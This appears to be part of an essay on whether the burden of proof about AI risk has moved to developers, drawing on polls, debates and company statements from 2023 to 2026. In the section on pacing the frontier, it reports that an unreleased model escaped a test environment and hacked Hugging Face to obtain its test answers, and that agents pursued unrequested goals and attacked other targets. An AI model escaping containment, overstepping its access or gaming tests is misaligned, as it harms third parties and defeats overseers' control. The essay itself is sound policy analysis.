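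It seems reasonable for the burden of proof to depend on the worst harm a system could do. If people could repair the harm, the government should have to show the danger before blocking the system. If the harm could be permanent and worldwide, the developer should have to show that the system is safe first. Someone has to decide which group each system belongs to, and the evidence on that may be inconclusive too. Legislators usually rely on the amount of computing used in training, because officials can check it before anybody knows what the system can do. SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ operations, the Anthropic draft at 10²⁵, and the proposed agreement bans everything above 10²⁴. But Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies to all of these thresholds, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A better rule would use computing only to decide which models to test, and would ask for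 a full safety case from developers whose models show dangerous capabilities.

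## Checking whether the burden moved in public debate

A law can specify who has to prove what. In public debate nobody writes the rule down, so we have to infer it from what people demand of each other and what they do when nobody can answer. If the burden of proof had really moved from the people who warn about AI to the people who build it, three things should be true:

- People ask sceptics for numbers as often as they ask those who warn.
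- When the evidence is inconclusive, developers hold back.
- Developers pay for the evidence and let outsiders check it.

The burden of proof could also have stayed with those who warn of the risk and only changed form. A critic in 2014 could demand proof that there is a risk, while a critic who grants the risk can demand proof that it exceeds the benefits or that a pause would work. These newer demands can be harder to meet, even though they sound more generous. Suppose a campaigner has a 70% chance of persuading a neutral listener of any one disputed claim. If she only has to show that the risk is real, her chance of success is 70%. If a critic grants that but asks her to show both that the risk is large enough and that a pause would reduce it, her chance falls to 49%, assuming the two claims are independent.

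Both new demands are reasonable, but the burden hasn't moved if the critic wants to go ahead even when nobody can meet them.

People can also meet a burden of proof without moving it. When a prosecutor wins a case, the next defendant is still presumed innocent. So wider agreement that AI is dangerous isn't enough to show that the burden has moved, because the people warning about it may just have found better evidence.

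### The Munk Debate of June 2023

On June 22, 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series, put the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" to a live audience. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. In the opening vote, 67% of the audience agreed with the resolution and 33% disagreed, according to the LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

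Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions by the end. Since the sceptics gained votes, that implies a closing vote of about 64% to 36% against them. The technology blog Global Nerdy put their gain at 4%. The side that gains votes wins a Munk Debate, so the sceptics, LeCun and Mitchell, won, although nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

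The shift may not have been real. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* pointed out that the voting system failed at the end, so people had to vote by email, and some may not have bothered. If 60% of those who had agreed and 69% of those who had disagreed voted again, agreement would fall from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* avoids this problem. The researchers gave attendees the same survey before and after the Harvard event in March 2026, and matched the answers of 89 people. Afterwards, their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70%. This audience was as self-selected as the Munk audience in 2023, but everyone, including the sceptics, had to give a probability. The Munk audience voted only yes or no, so someone who put the risk at 2% could vote the same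 way as someone who put it at 60%.

The Munk resolution was also about the old question of whether AI poses a threat at all. Most of the audience disagreed with the sceptics, so in practice the sceptics had to do the persuading. But the audience did not have to decide what should happen if there is a threat, such as whether developers should stop until they can show their systems are safe.

### How polls assign the burden

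Polls come closer to answering that question, though their wording often influences the results. Gallup and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, both ran surveys in 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes another from that year, by YouGov for Yahoo News. The polls from autumn 2026 include AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a survey of voters reported in Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

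| Poll | Date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go fast |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe, or never |
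| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30, 2026 | Americans | Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |
| Survey reported by Mousicos | Published October 30, 2026 | US voters | Do you support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI? | More than half opposed |

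(Apart from AP-NORC's three answers, the table paraphrases the questions.)

The Yahoo and Quinnipiac questions are about the size of the danger, not who has the burden of proof. They also measure different things, so the rise from 53% to 73% doesn't show that fear grew. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity could be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. That person could also give either answer to YouGov (2026), which asked Britons on September 10 whether AI "ending all human life" was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect".

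AP-NORC used the present speed as the baseline and asked whether it was wrong. Its question didn't mention any loss from slowing down, which makes "too fast" an easy answer. Gallup did mention a loss, and 80% still chose the rules, which is better evidence that people would accept some delay. But "more slowly" could mean a month or a decade, and hardly anyone answering would have had Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day in mind.

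Only the Future of Life Institute's answer puts the burden on developers outright, because "until it is proven safe" means that AI companies have to wait if the evidence is inconclusive. A respondent who found that appealing may not have realised that it could amount to a ban. An industry group could get a very different result by asking whether the government should have to prove that an AI is dangerous before banning it, since that also sounds fair.

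CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances from it. Campaigners for a pause therefore can't count everyone who answers "too fast" as a supporter.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. People can call everything important, so these ratings don't show what they would give up. Still, the most common political argument against slowing down is that China would catch up, and Americans rated competing with China lowest of these three goals.

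In July 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The AP-NORC figures from 2026 are 64% and 8%. The questions differ too much to call this a fall in support for slowing AI down, but there is no sign of a rise. The American public seems to have wanted AI companies to go carefully since at least 2023, so on this evidence its view of the burden hasn't changed. A better test, which none of these polls included, would be to ask people whether a company should be allowed to release an AI system when experts can't agree that it is dangerous.

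### The calls to pace the frontier

The phrase "pacing the frontier" came from employees before their bosses took it up. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development, because society "may need the option to buy time", but they didn't yet ask anybody to slow down.

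About a week earlier, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to its test. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He told the BBC that without a slowdown there was a strong chance that "we could all die in the immediate future", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

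Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that, in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of AI agents had pursued a goal together in ways nobody had asked for, even attacking unrelated targets. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

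He proposed three steps, none of which is a pause. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

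Amodei also said he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, so extra time would have been of little use. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could therefore "greatly reduce the risk". By the earlier count of lives, a two-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. That is about a third of a 5% risk and a twelfth of a 20% risk, so a great reduction would probably be enough in either case. Pacing would also lose less than a full delay, because some progress would continue.

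This is the demand to "prove that a pause would work", and Amodei now says it can be met. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published that January, he had complained that some prominent voices in 2023 and 2024 "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". He expected people who wanted drastic action to justify it, and in September he offered a justification himself. So when he changed his mind, he met the burden of proof rather than moving it.

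### Who agreed and who objected

Elon Musk replied that Amodei was right. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Fortune that rules and standards were not yet good enough for AI to keep advancing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the idea, at least in principle. But White found in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world were divided over how to balance safety and innovation.

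President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He was in effect demanding proof that slowing down wouldn't hand the lead to a rival, more than denying that AI is dangerous. John Strand, who owns an information security company, told TechRadar he had suspected that the companies' calls were purely for show. After seeing the governments' reactions, he thought it hardly mattered whether they were, because neither country would slow down unless it believed the other would too.

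The Chinese government dismissed the calls as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". It had some reason to be suspicious. In his essay, Amodei asks for coordination with authoritarian governments but also says that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. A government is unlikely to accept limits on how fast it develops AI from someone who openly wants it to stay behind. The two countries did agree that month on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This was probably easier to agree on because sharing information about accidents commits neither side to slowing down.

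Other critics objected to the alarm itself. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called anxiety about AI rational but the previous ten days of discussion "absurd and irresponsible". Neither objection requires a low estimate of the risk, but both leave the people warning of extinction with the burden of justifying the attention they get.

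Many campaigners thought pacing did not go far enough. Marchers in London had demanded a pause until laws provided safety measures and democratic control. Their demand would make AI companies stop first and wait for permission, whereas Amodei's plan would let them continue while evaluators check them. Hendrycks later called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, which would also require companies to stop first.

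### What the companies accepted

*On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* (Parra-Orlandoni, 2026) points out a related contrast in Anthropic's language. Six days after Amodei warned of catastrophic damage, the company announced that it was embedding outside evaluators to test its models and safeguards. Amodei's essay describes AI as a danger to civilisation, while the announcement describes it as something to assess and manage. The wording affects the burden because people expect whoever is creating a danger to stop, whereas risk management usually assumes that the activity will continue.

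On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

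So the companies have accepted part of the third test. They will produce more evidence about their own systems, and Anthropic at least will let outsiders see a good deal of it. But they haven't accepted the second test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic will therefore stop only if it becomes convinced that safe AI is impossible. If the evidence is inconclusive, it will keep building, though more slowly if others agree to do the same.

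Amodei also objects to asking whether AI's benefits are worth its risks, as if the odds were fixed. He thinks the risk depends on how people build AI, and that good choices can make it very small. He is right that the odds aren't fixed, but the claim that careful building makes the risk very small needs as much evidence as a claim that the risk is large. Laws based on his five proposed principles, which include compulsory risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself, would produce some of that evidence. As long as most of these measures are voluntary, the companies have taken on part of the work of proving safety without accepting the consequences that should follow if they fail.

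### Whether admitting danger alarms people

In *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026), published on September 14, the editor of Noema magazine doubted that a company would reassure people by admitting a danger and promising to manage it. Gardels welcomed a prudent pause but asked whether anyone could develop and enforce safeguards good enough to stop AIs from escaping human control.

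The claim in the title is plausible. Most people can't check an argument about AI, so they judge it by who is making it. Listeners can put an activist's warning about AI down to temperament, but it is harder to dismiss a chief executive who says his own product is dangerous. A promise of outside inspectors also leads people to think there is something to inspect.

The polls don't show whether this happened. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a series of warnings that September, which fits Gardels's claim. But the public learned about the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay within a short time, and any of them could have frightened people. YouGov asked its question about the end of human life on September 10, two days before the essay appeared. To isolate the effect of a concession, a pollster could show one random group a company's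 admission, show another the same facts from a journalist, and ask both the same question.

Even if conceding danger raises anxiety, it doesn't necessarily move the burden, because frightened people can still let the companies carry on. In the Yahoo poll, taken almost a year before these events, more than half of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles describes people reading that AI might kill everyone and then asking a chatbot to draft an email.

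Gardels also recalls a rule that would change what the companies have to do. About two years before his essay, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had told Noema that people should unplug AI agents once the agents start communicating in ways that humans can't understand. The rule passes the second test because it makes ignorance a reason to stop. Its weakness is that it needs a clear moment to act, and Schmidt himself expected capabilities to build up month by month, with no single day when everyone would realise the limit had been reached.

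### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics think the companies concede the danger because it helps them. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can also serve as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story.

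Ball's version is hard to reconcile with the history. The industry may have made the story famous, but it didn't invent it. In 1960, Wiener was already warning about machines that nobody could stop in time. Bostrom was arguing about superintelligence in an academic journal in 2003, when Google and Microsoft were the only ones of today's leading AI companies that existed.

A stronger argument is that the companies benefit from the remedies. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), commenting on the July statement, notes that regulation would make it harder for new companies to enter the market and so help the largest ones keep their position. An agreement among competitors to develop products more slowly could also help them, because each could spend less without losing customers to the others. Competition law usually forbids such agreements for this reason. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing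 would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. That makes the plan easier to accept, but it also means that the current leaders would give up very little.

Some people who gave these warnings, however, had a lot to lose. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups and accused both former employers of gambling with people's lives, which does little to promote either company. The signatories of the July statement worked for fiercely competing companies, although many of them probably own shares that would gain from a well-managed slowdown. Huxiu's commentary, which makes the point about market power, also says that the signatories had really seen AI's abilities growing faster than people could check and fix the problems. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, but this is weak evidence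 because it is the company's own account.

The warnings have also created political trouble for the industry. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A company that wanted only to sell chatbots could surely have marketed them in a way that encouraged less regulation.

Self-interest can explain almost any position here. A leading company could want a slowdown to keep its lead, and one that is behind could want it to catch up. A more useful test is whether a company accepts rules that would hurt it. Giving outsiders the same access as employees is some evidence of sincerity, because they might find something embarrassing. Anthropic's draft bill is evidence against sincerity, because it would have required the government to prove an imminent catastrophe before blocking a model. Most likely, the motives are mixed, and people who sincerely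 fear the technology prefer the remedies that would hurt their companies least.

Motives matter less for the burden of proof than critics suggest. If companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products, the public should give their warnings less weight. But then it should also distrust their assurances that they can manage the danger, and ask for evidence from someone else.

### The November 2026 debate

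The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together two researchers on November 27 for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind was the more sceptical, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was the more worried. They agreed on much more than Patel had expected.

Patel first asked Erdil why he thought extreme superintelligence was unlikely to come soon, and then asked Kokotajlo why he thought it likely. Erdil said their main disagreement was about whether AIs could speed up AI research so much, using the same chips, that ten years of progress might take six months. He put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10 to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Here a sceptic had to answer first, and he gave a probability and explained it, whereas Lanier and Brooks had not put a probability on their forecasts in 2014. By the first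 test this is a real change, at least in this conversation.

Kokotajlo also corrected Patel's introduction, which had described him as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. He said he didn't expect everyone to be dead by then, but he thought people would probably lose control to AIs with the wrong goals unless the companies slowed down substantially.

The two agreed that even Erdil's figure is high enough that society needs a proper plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a global treaty later. They disagreed about how well future AIs, far more numerous and capable than people, would treat humanity, and about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice.

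Yet Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel chose a line from the conversation as the episode's subtitle: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." This argument has some merit, because a pause the public doesn't understand could lose support before it achieves anything. But the same reasoning can justify waiting indefinitely, since people may understand the stakes only after AI has become much more dangerous.

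Erdil's own estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of such an explosion of progress makes this question important. Suppose, for illustration, that the explosion would lead to catastrophe one time in four (this figure isn't Erdil's). The chance of catastrophe within three years would then be 2.5 to 5%. In the running example, a delay that removed a fifth of the risk was worthwhile if the risk was above 2.5%. Someone with these beliefs who opposes a pause must therefore think that it would remove less than a fifth of the risk, or that a later pause would remove more. So the disagreement is about whether pausing now would work. Among experts, the burden has mostly changed form, and the person who wants the pause usually has to show that it would work.

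One exception came in the interview with Patel eleven days earlier, when Christiano argued that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the companies would no longer be able to slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong. Under this proposal, developers would have to stop first and then show that they are ready to continue. They could do so by letting professional hackers try to break in, and the result would be much easier to judge than whether a superintelligence would be safe.
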